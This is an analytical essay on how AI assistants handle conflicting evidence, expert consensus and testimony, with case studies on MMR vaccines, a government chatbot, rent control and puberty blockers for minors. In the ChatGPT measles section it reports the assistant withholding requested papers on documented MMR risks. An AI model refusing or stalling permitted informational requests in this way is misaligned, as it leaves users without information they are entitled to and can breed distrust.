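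A placebo trial of the existing MMR vaccine would need about 53,000 children in each group to detect a rise in autism from 30 to 33 per 1,000, with 80% power and the usual significance threshold. Researchers would have to leave one group without measles protection for years while they waited for diagnoses. The observational studies have already followed more than ten times as many children.

Detecting rare harms requires even larger trials. The Cochrane review estimated that MMR causes about one case of immune thrombocytopenia, a bleeding disorder, per 40,000 doses. A trial would have to vaccinate about 120,000 children to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Researchers found this harm through observational studies, which people who demand trials tend to dismiss.

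GRADE doesn't support the argument that vaccines are unproven without new placebo trials. Di Pietrantonj and colleagues found that one dose of MMR reduced the risk of measles by 95%. The estimate came from cohort studies, which start at low certainty under GRADE, but the reviewers rated it as moderate. A twentyfold reduction is far beyond the threshold at which raters consider raising certainty by two levels.

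By contrast, the claim that MMR causes autism became famous through a 1998 paper describing 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Under the 1979 ranking, that paper would be at the bottom and the Danish cohorts well above it.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

Kennedy told a health summit on 29 September 2026 that AI could give patients "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". The same day, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder pointed out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs.

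A chatbot with that restriction can't give a second opinion on those agencies' advice. In Goldman's terms, it is like the follower who repeats whatever the first expert says, so its agreement adds no evidence. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some things right and others wrong.

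Official sources sometimes contradict one another, or even themselves. A chatbot that read the CDC's autism page could quote the heading and tell a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, or quote the text below it and tell the parent that this claim isn't evidence-based. Either answer would follow a rule to rely on official sources. The heading was kept because of a political agreement, so a chatbot that quoted it would be giving the correct answer for a poor reason.

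The developers of the US government's new chatbot used Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). The chatbot soon contradicted Trump, including his false claim that he won the 2020 election, but Legum reported that its answers changed within hours. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, although it still contradicted some of Trump's other claims.

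Developers who build products on a model can usually restrict it in this way. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec puts developers' instructions above users' and gives developers broad latitude. Askell and Carlsmith let businesses that build on Claude limit it to certain tasks or have it decline some questions, but don't let them use it to give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health.

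Under those rules, Claude could act as a guide to government advice if users understood that role. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of tarot, where Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes its role clear. It should take more care with alternative medicine, where a misunderstanding could do harm. Similarly, an assistant can answer "What does the CDC advise?" from the CDC's website alone. But if a user asks "Is this vaccine safe for my baby?", an answer from the same source should at least mention that paediatricians disagree with the CDC.

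### ChatGPT on measles

General-purpose assistants can draw on more sources. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania had reported more than 1,000 measles cases by early October, the most of any state. Among other questions, the staff asked ChatGPT whether to vaccinate a child, whether the vaccine causes autism or contains toxic ingredients, and whether healthy food protects against measles.

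ChatGPT strongly recommended measles vaccination. It cited the CDC's advice to give two doses and put their effectiveness at 97%. It also said that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism, and that no diet protects against measles the way the vaccine does.

On most of these questions, ChatGPT didn't have to choose between sources, because the CDC, paediatricians and the studies all supported vaccinating children against measles. The exception was autism, where ChatGPT agreed with the research and the specialists rather than the CDC's rewritten page. That is the right answer for MMR, but one conversation doesn't show whether ChatGPT weighed the sources or repeated the majority view in its training text from before the page changed.

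ChatGPT did less well when the staff pretended to want help refusing vaccines and asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR. Its reply outlined a sensible plan to separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers. MMR does have documented harms, including occasional seizures brought on by fever, and a parent who is refused the papers may suspect that something is being hidden. An assistant can provide the papers and state the size of each risk.

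It handled two other requests better. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepted unvaccinated children, but pointed out that the practice might not sign vaccine exemptions. When a user asked how a parent could justify vaccine refusal to a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each worry.

The staff then asked for ways to persuade a sceptical relative, and ChatGPT listed five. One was a "regret test", which compares a vaccinated child who has a sore arm with an unvaccinated child who becomes seriously ill with measles. The answer included the caveat that the second outcome is less likely, but the comparison is persuasive mainly because it sets a mild outcome of one choice against a severe outcome of the other. Comparing a healthy unvaccinated child with a vaccinated child who had a seizure could make refusal look wise in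 the same way. Giving the probability of each outcome would be fairer, and would still favour the vaccine during an outbreak.

### The BMJ Open audit

A larger test produced worse results. In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. The questions were split evenly among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). Two experts rated the 250 answers. HealthDay (2026) reported that they judged 49.6% problematic, with 30% (75 answers) somewhat and 19.6% (49 answers) highly so. The faults included false balance.

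The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation and modelled some questions on tropes found online, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, so these figures don't mean that chatbots get half of all health questions wrong. Questions that assume a falsehood are a good test of whether a chatbot will correct the user, but most people ask more ordinary questions. Each chatbot also answered only ten questions per topic, too few for fine comparisons.

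The audit is also out of date. It was published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that many of the models had already changed by then, and that several companies were working on better health features. The newspaper also described a January 2026 study in *The Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half. Current models may do much better on both tests, but the audit can't show whether they do.

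Even a new audit of this kind would not show whether chatbots follow the evidence or the expert consensus when the two conflict. When experts rate answers on subjects where the two agree, a chatbot can score well by following either.

### Questions of policy

Assistants also answer questions about rent control, minimum wages and other policies, for which randomised trials are often impractical. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They mostly wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, so the accuracy of that information probably matters more than whether Claude reveals a political preference.

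Developers have mostly tested for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as defending a Republican policy and defending a Democratic one, and checked whether the models treated both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The test can detect favouritism, but a model could score perfectly while misstating what economists believe, as long as it did so equally for both sides.

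No published study seems to compare assistants' ordinary policy answers with surveys of experts, though suitable surveys exist. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks a panel of leading US economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. In 2012 it asked whether local limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities that used them, and 2% agreed while 81% disagreed. When it asked in 2013 whether a minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third agreed and about a third disagreed.

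An assistant that gave two equally long lists of arguments on both questions would be even-handed but misleading about rent control. One that waited for randomised trials would have little to say about rent control, although good evidence exists. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian studied a 1994 law in San Francisco that extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980 but not to newer ones. They compared the two groups and found that the law helped tenants stay in their homes, and that landlords subject to it cut the supply of rental housing by 15%.

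Neither the panel nor the study can settle whether a city should adopt rent control. Voters may value protecting current tenants more than keeping rents down for future ones, and economists have no special authority on that choice. So a good answer would report what economists agree on, describe the effects researchers have measured, and leave the choice to the user.

Researchers could test this by rephrasing the panel's statements as ordinary questions for an assistant, without mentioning the panel, and comparing the agreement it reports with the economists' votes. The fairest test would use new questions and record the assistant's answers before the panel publishes its votes.

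## What each position would have an assistant say about gender dysphoria in minors

Evidence ratings, professional guidelines and personal testimony conflict over whether adolescents with gender dysphoria should take puberty blockers and hormones. Gender dysphoria is distress that arises when a person's sex at birth doesn't match the gender they identify with. Puberty blockers suppress sex hormones, which stops the physical changes of puberty. Doctors first used them for children whose puberty began too early. Some adolescents with gender dysphoria start them at the first signs of puberty and later take testosterone or oestrogen to develop characteristics of the other sex.

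Supporters of treatment argue that puberty itself can do these adolescents lasting harm, because a deep voice or breasts are hard to reverse. Daphna Stroumsa and Kellan Baker made this case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2026. According to Vaca (2026), in *NEJM, the ‘World’s Most Prestigious Medical Journal’*, they wrote that withholding treatment until adulthood is "not a neutral approach" and linked the delay to poorer mental health and less trust in doctors.

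Supporters and opponents of medical treatment both believe they are protecting children from permanent harm. Opponents argue that an adolescent's feelings about their sex can change, that nobody can predict whose will, and that treatment may leave a healthy young person infertile. HHS's *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) adds that many adolescents with gender dysphoria have other psychiatric conditions that respond to psychotherapy.

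### What the systematic reviews found

Researchers at the University of York carried out several reviews for the Cass Review, a four-year inquiry into England's gender services for young people led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass. In one of these, *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence*, Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found 50 studies of puberty blockers. They set aside 24 as low quality and summarised the rest, almost none of which could show cause and effect. The drugs did stop puberty, and several studies found that they reduced bone density. The reviewers could draw no conclusions about the drugs' effects on gender dysphoria, mental health or cognitive development.

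In one British study, all the adolescents received psychological support, and some also started puberty blockers after six months. Both groups functioned better after the first six months. The group on blockers kept improving, and at 18 months it was doing considerably better than the group still waiting. But the adolescents who waited weren't immediately eligible for blockers, so the groups may have differed from the start.

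Two other studies found no change in gender dysphoria among minors taking puberty blockers. Opponents see this as a failure. Supporters reply that doctors prescribe blockers to stop distress from growing as puberty advances, so no change could be a success. Neither study had an untreated group to compare against, so neither can show who is right.

*Puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in youth* (Miroshnychenko, Roldan and colleagues, 2025), from McMaster, applied GRADE to evidence from 10 studies, none of them randomised. In the two that compared overall functioning after a year, treated adolescents improved by 7.67 points more on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval from 2 fewer to 17.34 more). But fewer than half the participants provided data, and the studies didn't adjust for differences such as family support. The raters judged the certainty of the evidence very low.

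The same team reviewed studies of hormones in people whose average ages ranged from 15 to 25. *Gender-affirming hormone therapy for individuals with gender dysphoria* (Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one study, people taking hormones had 27% lower odds of depression. It also reports with high certainty that 4% of people had a cardiovascular event between 7 and 109 months after treatment. That figure came from a study without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these events the hormones caused.

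| Review | Studies | Effect on mental health | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| York, blockers | 50 | No conclusion possible | 1 study of high quality, 25 moderate, 24 low |
| McMaster, blockers | 10 | Very uncertain | Very low certainty |
| York, hormones | 53 | May improve in the short term | 1 study of high quality, 33 moderate, 19 low |
| McMaster, hormones | 24 | Mostly very uncertain; depression may be less common | Mostly very low certainty, one result low |

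(The York hormone review is Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence*.)

The York ratings describe single studies and the McMaster ratings describe whole bodies of evidence, so having 25 studies of moderate quality doesn't mean the evidence has moderate certainty under GRADE.

Other reviewers sound more positive. *Psychological and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Gender-Affirming Medical Care* concludes that treatment is generally associated with better mental health. In one study it describes, 40 adolescents on blockers had clearly lower anxiety and depression scores than 398 who weren't taking them. Adolescents who obtain blockers may also have more supportive parents, so this difference doesn't contradict the McMaster team, which asked whether the drugs caused such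 differences.

University of Utah researchers went further in a 2025 review for their state's legislature. According to Stroumsa and Baker, the researchers found treatment effective for mental health and safe for bones. The York and Utah findings on bones may both be right if bone density recovers later. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* cites a review that called the losses temporary, but that review relied on studies that followed patients only briefly.

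HHS (2025) combined earlier systematic reviews and rated the quality of the evidence on psychological outcomes, quality of life, regret and long-term health as very low. Where earlier reviewers hadn't used GRADE but had written something like "we are very uncertain", HHS counted that as "very low". This shortcut is reasonable, but some of the ratings are therefore HHS's interpretations of the earlier reviewers' wording.

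The evidence on puberty blockers is so uncertain that the drugs could help more than the studies suggest, do nothing for mental health, or make it worse. A parent who is told either that blockers "don't work" or that science has proved their benefit has therefore been misinformed.

The same caution applies to harms. HHS acknowledges that systematic reviews contain little evidence on them, but calls harm "less uncertain" than benefit, partly because of known physiology. That reasoning is strong for infertility, since a child who goes straight from blockers started early in puberty to the other sex's hormones may never produce mature eggs or sperm. It is weaker for harm to cognition, on which the York team found too little evidence to draw a conclusion. Supporters of treatment also reason soundly from physiology when they say that stopping puberty prevents a voice from breaking.

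### What professional bodies and governments advise

The Endocrine Society, which represents hormone specialists, and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) support blockers for some adolescents in early puberty and hormones for some older ones, as *Creating the Trans Youth Research Network* explains. In its 2017 guideline, the Endocrine Society said it gave more weight to psychological wellbeing and to avoiding unwanted, irreversible physical changes than to the possible harms of suppressing puberty early. WPATH's 2022 standards ask clinicians to assess each adolescent's maturity instead of applying a minimum age for these drugs. The American Academy of Pediatrics has supported access since 2018, and in 2023 it reaffirmed its policy and commissioned a systematic review.

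Some of this advice is stronger than the evidence supports. According to Gender Clinic News' *Which way to go*, Guyatt told the *BMJ* in 2023 that the Endocrine Society had sometimes paired strong recommendations with weak evidence. HHS makes more serious accusations against WPATH, including that it suppressed systematic reviews and removed minimum ages because of political pressure.

Finland in 2020 and Sweden in 2022 made psychotherapy the first treatment, according to The New Atlantis' *What Comes After Gender Affirmation?*, though neither ruled out drugs in every case. England's health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in March 2024. Their reasons were the weak evidence and a rapid change in the number and type of patients. But a 2025 guideline from medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows blockers and hormones after individual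 assessment.

HHS's report followed an order by President Trump. The American Academy of Pediatrics condemned the first version within hours, saying it "relies on a narrow set of data and perspectives", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Final Trump Administration Report Sharply Questions Benefits of Medical Gender Care*. Stroumsa and Baker object that a political scientist led the work and that none of the contributors had treated transgender youth. In *We wrote the HHS review on treatment for minors with gender dysphoria* (2025), the contributors replied that European health authorities had found the same uncertainty years earlier. The final version came with peer reviews. Abbruzzese, Byrne and colleagues (2025) write that the American Psychiatric Association took part in the review but that the Academy and the Endocrine Society refused.

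The American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members against operating on minors, according to *Pediatric gender transition needs evidence, not ideology* (Malone, 2026), but that advice doesn't cover blockers or hormones. In October 2026, HHS demanded that medical organisations explain their support for treatment, according to *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (Walker, 2026). The same month, a New Zealand judge set aside a ban on new prescriptions of blockers, finding that the government hadn't properly consulted the people affected (*Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Health*, La Hood, 2026). In November, interim national advice in Australia kept blockers as an option for certain children, according to *Australia defends puberty blockers and other trans news* (Molay, 2026).

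Supporters often cite the number of American medical associations that endorse treatment. HHS replies that a few committees influenced by WPATH produced this apparent consensus and that most doctors may not share it. By Goldman's reasoning, an association's endorsement adds little evidence if it adopted WPATH's view without checking it. But HHS offers no proof that most doctors disagree, and the sources on its own side are also linked. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group critical of these treatments for minors, paid for the McMaster reviews, according to BMJ Group's *Syntheses of available evidence suggest it’s impossible to determine pros or cons* (2025). A member of the society also helped write the HHS report.

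### What weak evidence justifies

In August 2025 Guyatt and several colleagues objected to how others were using the McMaster reviews. They feared people would cite the low ratings to deny care, and wrote that "It is unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care" (quoted in Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?*). They also argued that patients' autonomy matters more when certainty is low.

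The Advocate quotes Guyatt as saying, "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know." Guyatt added that patients' accounts are quite good evidence that treatment benefited them. That goes further than the reviews, which found the causal effect very uncertain. People can easily mistake the cause of an improvement, as parents did when they credited secretin.

Genspect's *Unconscionable Cowardice* attacks the statement, including the idea that doctors should defer more to patients when evidence is weak. HHS similarly says that patients may refuse any treatment but have no right to one that doesn't benefit them, and that clinicians should refuse to provide a treatment when its risks are disproportionate.

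GRADE supports part of each argument. Low certainty normally leads to a conditional recommendation, which leaves room for choice, but a panel can also make a conditional recommendation against a treatment or advise using it only in research. A low rating therefore justifies neither a ban nor a right to treatment, and "unconscionable" is a moral judgement that no systematic review could establish. Because the patients are minors, people also have to decide how much weight to give the wishes of the child and the parents.

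### Whether a trial is possible

A randomised trial could reduce the uncertainty, but some people on both sides oppose one. Supporters of treatment object to making adolescents wait for care they believe works. HHS says even a feasible trial may break ethical standards, because it would expose healthy children to serious risks. *Trial and tribulation* (Lane, 2025) reports that Cass favours a trial because some adolescents might benefit and because children deserve treatments tested to normal standards. *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health* (Wetherill, 2026) reports her warning that more children will come to harm without one.

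In November 2025, regulators approved a British trial called PATHWAYS, which originally planned to assign about 226 young people at random to start puberty blockers immediately or a year later. In February 2026, the medicines regulator said the minimum age should rise from 10 to 14 because of an "unquantified risk" of long-term harm, according to *Puberty blockers clinical trial paused after ‘new concerns’ from regulator* (Murphy-Johns, 2026). *Minimum age set for puberty blockers trial* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) reported a final compromise of 11 for girls and 12 for boys. Recruitment would not begin before 1 August, according to *An update on the PATHWAYS TRIAL* (Health Research Authority, 2026). The High Court dismissed a legal challenge on 31 July, according to *Puberty blockers trial can go ahead as court throws out challenge* (Wetherill, 2026).

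The delayed-start design removes part of the ethical objection, because nobody in the trial has to go without treatment permanently. An Australian team has used it to test testosterone in 64 transgender adults. After three months, those who started immediately had less gender dysphoria and depression than those who waited. But they knew they were taking testosterone, so their expectations may have affected the results, and results in adults are only indirect evidence for 12-year-olds. PATHWAYS will have the same problem with expectations, since adolescents can tell whether puberty has stopped. It also can't show within a few years whether patients will later regret losing their fertility.

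### People who benefited and people who regret treatment

Stroumsa described a patient, Caleb, who took puberty blockers at 12 and testosterone at 15, and whose life improved significantly. McDeavitt, who helped write the HHS report, argued against treatment in the same issue. Gent (2026) replied from personal experience in *Here's why that New England Journal of Medicine article is harmful*, and was relieved not to have known McDeavitt as a child.

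Keira Bell took blockers at 16 and testosterone at 17 in England, had her breasts removed at 20, and later stopped identifying as male. She has said clinicians should have questioned her more about her reasons for wanting to transition. Bell joined the legal challenge to PATHWAYS, according to Sex Matters' *The puberty-blocker trial*. HHS says that prominent supporters of treatment have dismissed or ignored people like her.

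Surveys give some idea of how common each experience is, but they recruit different people. Kristina Olson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 young people who had begun treatment as adolescents. They had started blockers about five years earlier on average, and nine expressed regret. Most of the 220 had transitioned socially as children with their families' support, so the result may not apply to someone whose dysphoria began at 14. Lisa Littman (2021) surveyed 100 people who had transitioned medically or surgically and then reversed course, many of whom had started as adults. Only 24 had told their clinicians that they had reversed course, so clinics may undercount such patients, though the survey can't show how common they are.

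HHS acknowledges that nobody knows the true rate of regret. It also makes the fair point that patients can regret a justified treatment or be satisfied with an unjustified one.

### Four answers to one parent

Suppose a parent asks whether puberty blockers would help a 12-year-old who has been distressed about their sex for years and has just started puberty. Here is how an assistant might answer if it carefully followed each policy.

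- **Evidence ranking:** Blockers would stop your child's puberty and may reduce bone density. It is very uncertain whether they would improve or worsen your child's mental health, because there are no randomised trials in this age group and the existing studies have serious flaws. That uncertainty doesn't settle whether to use them.
- **Expert consensus:** Specialists have no international consensus on this. The Endocrine Society and WPATH support blockers for some carefully assessed adolescents, while health authorities in England, Finland and Sweden restrict them and begin with psychological support. Both approaches include an assessment of your child's wider mental health, so that is a sensible place to start.
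- **All the evidence:** Blockers would prevent physical changes that are hard to reverse, and some studies found better mental health in adolescents who took them, though other differences between families could explain this. If your child goes from early blockers straight to hormones, there is good biological reason to expect a serious risk of infertility. The benefit to mental health is possible but unproven.
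- **Patients' testimony:** Some people treated at your child's age say that it relieved severe distress, while others regret treatment and say that clinicians missed other problems. Ask your child what is most distressing and what they hope blockers will change, and listen to people with both kinds of experience. Their accounts can suggest questions for a clinician, but they can't tell you how likely either outcome is.

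A parent could read all four answers without finding a contradiction. They differ mainly in what they put first and what they leave out, and an assistant could combine them in a few paragraphs. A complete answer should also say what the law allows where the family lives.

The policies conflict when an assistant applies them carelessly. It might report "very low certainty" as "doesn't work", or cite only American medical associations and call treatment settled. It might also call the drugs experimental and mention only the people who regret taking them.

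### Facts, values and wording

| Disagreement | Type | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| "Treatment helps" or "there is no evidence" | Mostly wording | Stating the estimated effect and its certainty |
| Whether dysphoria usually passes without treatment | Fact | Following children who meet current diagnostic criteria |
| Whether bone density recovers | Fact | Longer follow-up |
| Whether unwanted puberty is worse than a risk of infertility | Value | No study can |
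| Whether weak evidence favours caution or choice | Value | No study can |

HHS says existing research suggests dysphoria passes without treatment in most cases. Stroumsa and Baker answer that these studies are outdated and included many children who wouldn't meet modern criteria. In another British study, 43 of 44 adolescents went on from blockers to hormones. Supporters take this as a sign that clinicians chose the right patients, while opponents worry that blockers make later treatment more likely. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

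Whether treatment saves lives is also a question of fact. HHS found no evidence that treatment reduces suicide, which is rare, and the comparative studies in the McMaster reviews didn't measure suicide deaths. An assistant shouldn't tell a parent that their child will die without treatment, or that treatment is known to have no effect on suicide. If the child is suicidal, the family needs urgent help whatever they decide about blockers.

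A simple calculation shows how people can agree on the facts and still choose differently. Let *p* be the chance that a child would be better off with treatment, *W* the harm of withholding it from a child who needed it, and *T* the harm of treating a child who didn't. Treatment has the lower expected harm when:

p > T ÷ (T + W)

If a parent considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly treating a child seems three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Two parents who differ in this way but both put *p* at 60% would make opposite choices, even if neither had misread a study. Nobody has a reliable value for *p*, and an assistant shouldn't choose *T* and *W* for the family. It can explain what each mistake might involve and ask which the parent and child fear more.

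### How models answer

No published study seems to have tested how models answer this question. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) studied bias about transgender people, but a model without that bias could still misreport the evidence on puberty blockers.

Auditors could pose as two parents, one who hopes the child will start puberty blockers and one who hopes to prevent it, and ask an assistant the same question. The assistant could reasonably change its tone or practical help, but it should give both parents the same estimate, the same certainty and the same account of who disagrees.
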